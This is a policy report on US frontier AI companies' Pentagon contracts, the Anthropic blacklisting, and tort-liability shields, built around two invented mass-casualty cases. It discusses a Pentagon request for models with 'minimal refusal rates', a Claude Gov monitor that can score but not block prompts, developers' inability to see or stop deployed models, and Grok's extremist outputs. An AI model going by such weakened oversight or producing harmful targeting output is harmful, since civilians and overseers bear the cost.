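# Military contracts for frontier AI models and legal shields for their developers

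## Who answers for what an AI model does: the basic ideas

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. Since 2024, the US companies that build them have gone from restricting military use to selling to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. One company, Anthropic, has fought the Pentagon in court over who sets the limits on use. Over the same period, legislators have argued over who should pay when an AI model causes serious harm, and AI developers have backed bills that would limit their liability (their legal duty to pay for harm). Both disputes concern responsibility. A model is not a legal person and cannot pay damages, so when its output leads to deaths, legal responsibility has to fall on particular people or companies.

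### Models, developers and deployers

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a model as a complex mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs. Until recently, the commercially important models were narrow, so one that steered a car could not also diagnose a disease. Developers train a frontier model on much of the text on the internet and then train it further, after which the same model can write software, help with research and deal with customers. Increasingly, it can also work as an agent, forming a plan and carrying it out through other software. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the handful of companies that dominate the field.

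"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators have tended to define these models by the computing power used to train them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI safety, covers companies whose models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill, would also count any model whose computing cost exceeded $100 million.

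The developer of a model is the company that trains it, and the deployer is whoever uses it in a product or an operation. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when people use its chatbot. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would make a deployer liable as a developer if the deployer changed the system's purpose or design in a way that the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably anticipate.

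### Two invented cases

Suppose a chemical company licenses a frontier model and sets it up as an agent to run a plant. The agent reads the sensors and works the valves without an employee approving each step. One night it opens the wrong valve, releasing toxic gas that drifts into the neighbouring town and kills 120 people. Call this the plant case.

In the clinic case, the US military uses a frontier model to read satellite images during a war abroad. The model labels a clinic a command post. An officer accepts the label and orders a strike, which kills 120 people.

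Both cases are plausible. Ramakrishnan cites research according to which AI agents already recommend military actions and will soon be used in energy management, transport networks and other critical infrastructure. The Pentagon's AI strategy singles out frontier models for battlefield use, and Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that the military has adopted them much faster than anyone can test them for real-world risks. The developers set most of their own safety standards, and their tests don't cover the law of war or support for military decisions.

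Each case has a developer that trained the model and a deployer that relied on it, and the toll is the same. The customer is a chemical company in the plant case and the U.S. armed forces in the clinic case, a difference that matters a great deal for the families.

### What a lawsuit does

The families in the plant case would turn to tort law. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed most of its principles case by case, according to *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress.

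The most obvious purpose of a lawsuit is compensation. A plaintiff, the person who sues, can recover money for physical injury and property damage, and often for pain and suffering. If the defendant behaved especially badly, a court may add punitive damages, an amount beyond the loss that is meant to punish.

The prospect of paying damages should also make companies careful beforehand. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue that an AI developer that takes substantial precautions lowers both the chance that its model hurts someone and the chance that a court finds it at fault if the model does. They concede that this incentive is limited, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Damages beyond that amount give it no further reason to take care. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay the full damages "judgment-proof".

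Lawsuits also force disclosure. Before a trial, during discovery, each side can demand documents from the other and question its staff under oath. For the families in the plant case, this could be the only way to learn how the developer had tested the model and whether its engineers knew that the model made mistakes with industrial controls. Ramakrishnan expects that where a model has behaved egregiously, the plaintiff will probably find enough evidence of carelessness to get the case before a jury. But he also sees that fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate their models' risks or publish what they find, and society depends heavily on them to do both. Disclosure in court is also limited because most viable claims end in a settlement. Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five suits over harm to teenagers, so no jury will weigh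 the evidence in them.

What the families must prove depends on the kind of claim they bring.

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the plaintiff an injury the law recognises. To prove causation, the plaintiff has to show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them was direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm. In the plant case, the families might argue that the developer marketed its agent for industrial control without testing it on valves, or that the chemical company gave the agent control without a mechanical safeguard. Both claims could be true, and both companies could be liable.

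Under strict liability, someone must pay for harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the standard examples: your neighbour is liable if rubble from his blasting hits you or his pet tiger bites off your hand, because the law treats such activities as abnormally dangerous. Weil thinks frontier AI development should be treated similarly. Courts may well not follow him, since, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, they are slow to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities.

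Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for harm from defective products. The plaintiff must prove that the product was defective when the defendant sold it and that the defect caused the injury, but generally not that the seller was careless. The American Law Institute's summary of the law, quoted in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), lists defects in manufacturing, design, and instructions or warnings. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item from an otherwise sound production line, so the category fits poorly with software, which the developer copies exactly. A plaintiff suing over a model would more naturally challenge its design or the warnings that came with it. Lawyers often classify product liability as strict liability, but van der Merwe and colleagues call it a mix of stricter and more negligence-like standards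 that varies from state to state.

Of these, only ordinary negligence clearly applies to AI developers today, in Ramakrishnan's reading. No state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product, or a service to which only negligence applies.

### Contract, courts and statutes

Responsibility for a model's act can be settled by the contract between developer and customer, by the courts, or by statutes that change what the courts may do.

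The contract comes first. In it, the developer and the customer agree on what the customer may do with the model, often by reference to the developer's usage policy, which sets out forbidden uses. They can also agree on who bears which costs, for instance through an indemnity, in which one side promises to cover what the other has to pay. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (Renic, 2026) describes the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a contract dispute over which legal, safety and ethical limits should bind the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's model. *Code of War* (Contrario ICL, 2026) concludes more broadly that the rules on the use of force now come increasingly from procurement deals and company safety systems, and less from treaties.

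That may be a fair account of how the military's conduct is limited, but it has little to do with compensation, because a contract binds only those who signed it, and the people in the town and the clinic signed nothing. A company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and that duty does not come from a contract. A private contract may also do little to limit liability in tort. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), the starting point for Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, a dealer had limited by contract what it owed the buyer of a car. California's Supreme Court held the limit "immaterial" and the dealer strictly liable in tort.

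Courts therefore decide what strangers can claim, even when no legislature has acted. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort liability "America's current default governance mechanism for frontier AI development". Each state has its own tort law, so the same accident could lead to different results in Texas and in California. There is also little precedent on general-purpose models. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a developer could plausibly be liable under existing law if, for example, a user told its model to make money, the model hacked into bank accounts, and the developer had failed to guard against that kind of malfunction. But they add that nobody yet knows how courts will define a developer's duty of care or decide which harms were foreseeable.

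Legislatures can change all of these rules by statute, to expand or limit liability. The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts proposed in October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act would void any term in a developer's contract with a deployer that unreasonably limits the developer's liability.

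Legislatures can also make suing harder. A liability shield is any rule that stops or limits lawsuits against a class of defendants. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation Shielding Businesses and Individuals from Tort Liability* (2020) describes more than a dozen federal statutes that do this or otherwise displace state tort rules. They treat injured people very differently. The 2005 gun law bars certain suits against manufacturers and sellers over the criminal misuse of a firearm. The 1986 childhood vaccine law sends people first to a no-fault compensation programme. The 1976 swine flu law made the United States the defendant in place of the vaccine makers, and let the government recover its money from them in some circumstances. So a shield for AI developers could leave the families in the plant case with no claim, a claim on a fund, or a claim against somebody else,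 depending on how the legislature drafts it. The usual argument for shields is that fear of litigation keeps companies from doing risky but valuable work. But a shield can also leave injured people without compensation and weaken the incentive to take care.

A safe harbour is a legal shield that protects only defendants who have met stated conditions. The bill before the Illinois General Assembly would create one for developers. They would not be liable for certain disasters, including some that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people, if they had published safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

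Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and Congress can displace state law expressly or by implication (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Preemption*, 2019). Because tort law is mostly state law, preemption can shield developers, but it need not. Developers would gain a great deal if Congress removed the states' rules on AI harm without replacing them, but might gain only uniformity if it substituted a demanding federal rule. A draft that senators were negotiating in September 2026 combined a federal duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

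### Where military sales and liability meet

Defence contracts and liability bills are separate matters in law and in politics. The Pentagon buys models by negotiating with one company at a time, as it did in 2025 with contracts worth up to $200 million each. Liability bills go through state legislatures and Congress, and their sponsors mostly have chatbots and civilian disasters in mind. A liability bill does not set the terms on which the Pentagon buys, and a Pentagon contract does not decide whether the neighbours of a chemical plant can sue. Some state laws keep the subjects apart on purpose. When the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois define the catastrophes they are meant to prevent, they leave out harm from lawful federal government activity, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. (That Illinois law is not the liability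 bill.)

Military contracts and legal shields overlap as subjects when a developer sells to a customer that is itself hard to sue. In the plant case, the chemical company is an ordinary defendant, so the families could still take it to court even if a statute shielded the developer completely.

In the clinic case the deployer is the United States. Under sovereign immunity, private citizens ordinarily cannot sue a government without its consent (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows suits over many wrongs by federal employees. The act has large exceptions, including claims that arise from combatant activities and claims that arise in a foreign country (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The strike on the clinic falls under both. That leaves the developer as the obvious target for a suit, but US law also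 protects some military suppliers. If that protection covers the developer, the families of the 120 dead may have nobody to sue in an American court.

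## How frontier AI companies sell to the Pentagon

The developer in the clinic case could be sued only because the armed forces were using its model. Some of the largest AI companies used to rule out such use. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, and OpenAI's terms once banned all military use. By May 2026, both had agreed to run their models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

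### From bans to bids

Google took seven years to reverse its position on military AI. It had supplied software to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to find objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter arguing that Google should not be in the business of war, and a few resigned. That June the company announced that it would let the contract lapse in 2019. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Maven continued without Google, and Palantir, a data analytics company, now runs its main software, the Maven Smart System.

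In February 2025 Google removed both pledges. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Five months later Google won a Pentagon contract for its frontier models. Kelly (2025), the vice-president who announced the contract, described a "long-standing collaboration" with the Pentagon, a description that omits Google's withdrawal from Maven.

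OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" use until early 2024, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. That January the company deleted the phrase but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or hurt people. It said the old wording had left unclear whether customers could do useful work such as building cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency. In April 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at Vanderbilt University that OpenAI was proud to work on national security, according to Newsio (2025).

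Anthropic reached the armed forces through other companies. In mid-2024 it began granting selected government agencies exceptions to its usage policy, for example to analyse foreign intelligence. Late that year it agreed with Palantir and Amazon to supply its models to US defence and intelligence agencies. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explains that Palantir already had approval for classified operations, so Claude could enter classified systems as a component of Palantir's software. In an essay in autumn 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain a military advantage over authoritarian states.

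Meta's case is different because it publishes its Llama models for anyone to download. The Llama licence forbade military use until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for US agencies working on defence and their contractors, including Palantir and Lockheed Martin. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the world should build on American open models before Chinese ones became the standard. Days before Meta made the exception, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military purposes. The licence prohibited this, but Meta had no practical way to stop anyone who already had the files.

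xAI, Elon Musk's company, came last. In July 2025 it launched a product line for the US government and said that it wanted to build custom models for national security customers, including some for classified environments (Fortune (2025) reported the plan). The timing was awkward. An update had just caused Grok, its chatbot, to produce racist and antisemitic comments and call itself "MechaHitler", and President Trump had recently threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. The Pentagon gave xAI a contract anyway.

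Most of these companies gave some version of the argument that democracies must put AI into their armed forces because rival states are doing so. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) makes this argument. It is a serious reason to sell to the military, but it doesn't settle what the conditions of sale should be. The companies disputed those conditions with the Pentagon and with each other in February 2026.

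Employees of frontier AI companies have had less influence over Pentagon contracts than in 2018, when Google's employees ended one. When OpenAI signed a deal for classified networks hours after the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, Altman faced what Scientific American describes as a massive backlash inside and outside the company. Three days after signing, OpenAI announced extra contract language on domestic surveillance. Its employees may have helped to change two clauses of the contract, though OpenAI's own account credits talks with the Pentagon and doesn't mention the protests. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reports that workers elsewhere in Silicon Valley rallied behind Anthropic and urged Amazon and Microsoft to take the same stand. Both companies signed classified-network agreements in May.

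### How the Pentagon buys a model

A developer's power to restrict what the military does with its model depends partly on how the military acquires the model. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman describes the main acquisition routes. She thinks the public argument about Anthropic wrongly treated a supplier's restrictions as new, when contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products.

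The traditional route is a negotiated contract under Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules. This route gives an agency the most room to demand its own terms on usage, data and transparency. It is also slow, so agencies in a hurry for AI tend to avoid it.

Agencies more often buy AI as ordinary commercial software, under Part 12 of the same rulebook. The starting point is the supplier's standard terms, including its usage policy. The government can ask for wider rights than other customers get, but the supplier has to agree and will often want more money. When an agency adds an AI feature, such as Microsoft's Copilot, to a software licence it already holds, the terms of that licence apply, and changing them means renegotiating the whole deal. Agencies can also order from a catalogue of agreements negotiated in advance by the General Services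 Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office. They then take the terms the GSA accepted and can rarely override them.

The Pentagon used other transaction agreements for its 2025 deals with the AI companies. These agreements, often for prototypes, are not subject to the Federal Acquisition Regulation and have no standard starting terms, so how far a supplier can restrict the Pentagon's use depends on who bargains better. OpenAI (2025) could therefore announce in June that every use would have to comply with its usage policies, then accept a standard of "all lawful purposes" for classified work eight months later.

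The last route is through an integrator, a company that builds other firms' models into its own product. The developer contracts with the integrator and may have no contract with the Pentagon for that use. If the developer wants to forbid a use, the integrator has to include the restriction in its own Pentagon contract and enforce it. Cloud providers can fill the same role. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) notes that Microsoft had approval to offer OpenAI's models at the highest level of classification months before OpenAI won its own Pentagon contract. OpenAI later amended its agreement with Microsoft so that rival clouds could sell its models to national security customers, according to LexisNexis, and it now has such a partnership with Amazon.

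In the clinic case, the families' lawyers would not know which contracts to ask for until they found out which of these routes the Pentagon had used to get the model.

Fast purchases on commercial terms make it hard for a company to enforce special restrictions, but Tillipman worries more that they make it hard for the government to obtain audit rights, data protection and a way to leave a supplier. She expects the punishment of Anthropic to make this worse, because companies afraid to negotiate will accept inadequate terms, including terms that are bad for the government.

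### The 2025 agreements

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI had already received its award a month earlier. The CDAO wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows" for combat, intelligence and office work.

The companies' announcements tended to emphasise administrative work. OpenAI's examples were health care for service members and their families, the analysis of purchasing data, and cyber defence. The official award notice put "warfighting" first. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to prototype capabilities that advance national security, and as a continuation of federal work begun more than a year earlier.

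A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, and its initial commitment to OpenAI was just under $2 million. Breaking Defense (2025) still thought the deal compared well with other large Pentagon technology contracts, because OpenAI was due to finish in about a year, while spending on the others can be spread over as much as a decade. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal awards, shows that the end date has since been extended by a year to June 2027. Its record, last updated on 31 March 2026, still puts the total committed at about $2 million, or 1% of the ceiling, though it may not include spending on classified work.

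The notices for Anthropic and Google give the same opening sum, $1,999,998. EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) reproduces a fourth notice with the same figure, which names the recipient as AIQ Phase LLC. This is presumably the company through which xAI signed, since the other three notices account for the other three awards. OpenAI's next known military deal had a lower nominal value, but more money was committed to it. In October 2025, US Cyber Command committed $3.5 million to OpenAI for a year of training on an AI platform.

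### What the released contracts require

The Intercept sued the government under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages on the four agreements and their amendments. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, helped with the suit. The government had blacked out much of the text, but the rest shows that the companies agreed to do far more than supply software.

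The companies' central task under the four agreements is to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Under all four, the companies also give the Pentagon access to their best language models, brief it on how those models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on its strategy for adopting AI. In return, they may receive test datasets for military uses, briefings on operations and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for future AI. Engineers and policy experts from each company take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on using AI responsibly.

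The companies must forecast the risks of their own upcoming models so that the Pentagon can avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the work. She added that developers' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favoured speculative dangers over ordinary ones. Developers know things about their unreleased models that no outsider can know, so the Pentagon has good reason to ask them, but relying on them alone would be a problem. The forecasts could also matter in a lawsuit, since a developer that had warned the Pentagon about a certain kind of error would struggle to argue later that the error was unforeseeable.

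OpenAI's engineers work especially closely with the military. An amendment dated 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI reportedly finalised its deal for classified networks, allows the company to place engineers with the armed forces to help them install and use its system. The engineers can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in each region of the world. OpenAI presents this as a safeguard, since people with security clearances will be there to see how the military uses its models. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, argues from the contracts as a whole that the companies are so deeply involved in the military's AI development that their supposed limits on it look doubtful. Both could be right, because an engineer at a headquarters may notice misuse that nobody in San Francisco would see, but a company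 that helps to run an operation has a harder time claiming afterwards that it only sold a tool.

The government redacted some of the most important passages. It withheld the descriptions of work it added to the agreements after 2025, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also withheld the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. The documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence that those companies have none, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

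The Intercept describes no clause on warranties (promises about how well a product will work), indemnity or limits on liability, and the clauses OpenAI has published contain none. This is only weak evidence that no such clause exists, because much of the text is still secret and reporters interested in surveillance and weapons could easily have passed over a standard indemnity. Outsiders also can't assume that the usual procurement clauses apply, since other transaction agreements don't have to include them. If the model in the clinic case was supplied under one of these agreements, the families would not know whether the developer had promised the Pentagon a certain standard of accuracy, or whether the Pentagon had promised to pay any damages the developer owed.

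### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Commercial models refuse some requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. Military customers find such refusals a nuisance. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, included in the released papers, listed work on "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as national security models with "minimal refusal rates".

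OpenAI denies agreeing to this. Its spokesperson told The Intercept (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*) that the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed version left it out. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

Several facts cast doubt on this account. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, which both parties signed on 6 February 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to an amendment with the same number, P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the clause was in the final contract, the government's lawyer in the lawsuit confirmed that it was, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days after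 that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all its text.

Officials do release the wrong version of a document from time to time, and a lawyer who had not negotiated the contract could have confirmed the wrong one in good faith. The signed P00003 would settle the matter, and whoever publishes it would have little to lose if the denials are true. Until then, both sides' accounts support only the narrower finding that the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses.)

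How alarming the request was depends on what the model was meant to stop refusing. Khlaaf reads the phrase as meaning few safeguards or none. But a model that refuses to discuss explosives at all is of little use to an intelligence analyst, and Anthropic, the company with the strictest public limits, advertised in 2025 that its Claude Gov models refuse less when handling classified material. OpenAI says it is not giving the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off" and that it keeps control of the safety software around them. A model could fit OpenAI's description and still refuse far less often than the public ChatGPT.

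### Classified networks and the replacement of Claude

Anthropic's models were already used in classified systems when, in February 2026, the company refused to allow their use for all lawful purposes without exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The Pentagon had already reached a deal with xAI for classified systems, and it reached one with OpenAI within hours of the declaration.

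On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on its classified networks: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and a start-up, Reflection. The list covers models and the hardware and services they run on, since Nvidia is best known for chips, and Amazon and Oracle for their clouds. The Pentagon said the companies had agreed to "lawful operational use" and published little else.

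Senator Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in July to ask for the text of all eight agreements (Warren 2026). She asked whether the terms were identical, whether any company had won language that the Pentagon had refused to Anthropic, and why the Pentagon had picked Reflection, which had not yet released a model. She also suspected the Pentagon of using the new deals to press Anthropic into dropping its conditions. The Pentagon's stated aim was to avoid "vendor lock", meaning dependence on a single supplier. It could have both motives, since having eight other suppliers can strengthen its bargaining position with Anthropic.

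For unclassified work, the Pentagon has a separate portal, GenAI.mil, which it opened in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. Officials had planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok soon afterwards, but the dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude, and the other two were not added until 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT was approved after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok are both cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data. The May agreements concern levels 6 and 7, which cover classified networks.

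Many people use the Pentagon's AI tools, but it is harder to tell how useful the tools are. In May the Pentagon counted 1.3 million users, who had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. In September one official complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil, and said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. Another official liked the tools so much that staff had to run every document through AI before bringing it in.

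The Pentagon took longer than the six months Hegseth had allowed to replace Claude on its classified systems. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for the job, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, after the deadline, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations with Anthropic, said the move was about 90% complete. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Maven Smart System had switched "months ago". On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story that Prensa Libre carried as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). By then a federal appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, although a lower court had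 ruled against the Pentagon in a separate case (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had a strong incentive to say this and gave no test results. He was more convincing when he said that, regardless of the quarrel, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, because that model could have fallen behind its rivals. The slow migration supports this argument, since removing one supplier took more than seven months even with an order from the secretary of defense.

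Other governments face the same dependence, and for most of them the leading suppliers are also foreign. France has turned to a domestic developer, Mistral, which is based in Paris. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement under which Mistral's models run on infrastructure that France controls. A year earlier, Mistral had formed a partnership with Helsing, a German maker of military drones and software. Britain has signed broad agreements with American developers, mostly for civil purposes. Forrester's *Government Technology Procurement Enters A New Era Of Strategic Transformation* describes Britain's deal with Google, which is meant to replace ageing computer systems in the police and the National Health Service and to train public servants. The deal bars Google from training its models on government data.

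### How much the money matters

The Pentagon's spending is small compared with the companies' sales. OpenAI put its annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, and Anthropic put its own at $14 billion in February 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported revenue of more than $400 billion for 2025. If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million with each of them over two years, the yearly payment would equal about 0.5% of OpenAI's revenue, 0.7% of Anthropic's and less than 0.03% of Alphabet's. By March 2026 the Pentagon had committed roughly $2 million to OpenAI, which is about an hour of the company's revenue.

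Civilian agencies have paid even less. In August 2025 the GSA arranged for them to get ChatGPT for $1 per agency and Claude for $1, and in September xAI offered them Grok for 42 cents. A year later, OpenAI waived its licence fee for governments at every level and halved its usage charges (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026).

Companies that sell at such prices must want something besides immediate revenue. One aim is future business, since an agency that has built its routines around one model will find it hard to switch. Another is reputation. LexisNexis notes that large corporate clients often see sensitive government work as a sign of a reliable supplier. The 2025 agreements also give developers access to military problems and test data they couldn't get elsewhere. And a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms may lose more than the contract. Hegseth ordered military contractors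 and their partners to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, which threatened far more of its income than the $200 million.

Low prices also affect who can afford the risk. An arms manufacturer can include the cost of insurance and expected lawsuits in the price of a missile. A developer that has received about $2 million for its work has no room in its price for those costs, and one large verdict over the clinic could cost it many times that amount. It would have good reason to ask the Pentagon for an indemnity or Congress for a legal shield.

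## What the models do in military use, and how well

In the clinic case, a model labels a building and an officer accepts the label. Real operations involve more people and software between the image and the strike, and the language model usually has a smaller role.

### From data to strike

Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, combines satellite and drone images, radar and intelligence reports to pick out potential targets, according to Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. Older kinds of AI, trained to recognise objects in pictures, mark vehicles and buildings. The intelligence agencies that supply the data can see how old an entry is and correct it, but everyone who uses the data after them depends on what they entered.

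A language model then works on the text. In Maven, Claude was used to scan and summarise documents quickly, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Maven can also suggest targets, rank them, and work out the fuel and munitions for a strike. An officer sees the results on one screen and can reject them. The model's developer may see nothing, and at this point can influence the model only through its earlier training, which may lead it to refuse.

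The next step is review. The clinic would be a deliberate target, meaning a fixed site that planners select in advance. According to Albergotti's military sources, Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of such sites that goes back decades, and military lawyers examine it. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers check again that the target is legitimate. If something looks odd, they can use software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Anyone who recognised a clinic would have it taken off the list, but reviewers with outdated information have little reason to look harder. Moving targets, such as a missile launcher on a road, presumably get a much shorter review.

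Finally, a commander orders the strike. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", and in July Warren asked Hegseth how the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

So the armed forces have the power to stop a strike at almost every step. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, told the BBC a few weeks into the war on Iran that a human always makes the ultimate decision, and that responsibility for using Maven's output must remain "with the military organisation". When the BBC asked whether commanders short of time might tell their officers to approve whatever Maven produced, he said that was a question for Palantir's military customers.

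### What Anthropic could see

The best evidence on how a government model differs from the public one comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over its exclusion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026) sets out undisputed facts, many of them about Claude Gov, a family of models for national security users. The Pentagon had run Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners since March 2025.

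The public Claude has three layers of protection: Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, separate safeguards monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and customers accept a usage policy. The separate safeguards are much weaker on Claude Gov. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitor can't block a request or change the model's behaviour. Claude Gov's usage policy is also looser. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

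Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two bans. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut it down. The models also don't change by themselves. To update one, Anthropic has to train a new model and hand it over. The Pentagon and the cloud providers then test the new model before approving it for operations, and Anthropic doesn't carry out or supervise those tests.

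In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. In its order, the court attributed the refusals to the agency's lack of a specially tailored Claude Gov model. That explanation is consistent with Anthropic's advertising, but it doesn't show how much less often Claude Gov refuses, or which requests it accepts that the commercial model rejects.

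These arrangements give the Pentagon less reason for its stated fear that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, and by August the government had largely dropped that argument. They also mean that Anthropic's limits on military use depended entirely on the customer's good faith, because Anthropic could have learned of a forbidden use only from a partner, a whistleblower or the news. Other suppliers may be better able to detect misuse. OpenAI, for example, controls the safety software around its models, which would give it some power to notice and stop misuse if that control works as the company says.

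### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the total reached 13,000 after a month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is one target every 86 seconds on the first day and roughly one every three and a half minutes afterwards. Analysts had put many of the fixed sites on the list years earlier, so the planning was less hurried than the rates make it look. But reviewers still had to do the final checks on all of them in a day or two.

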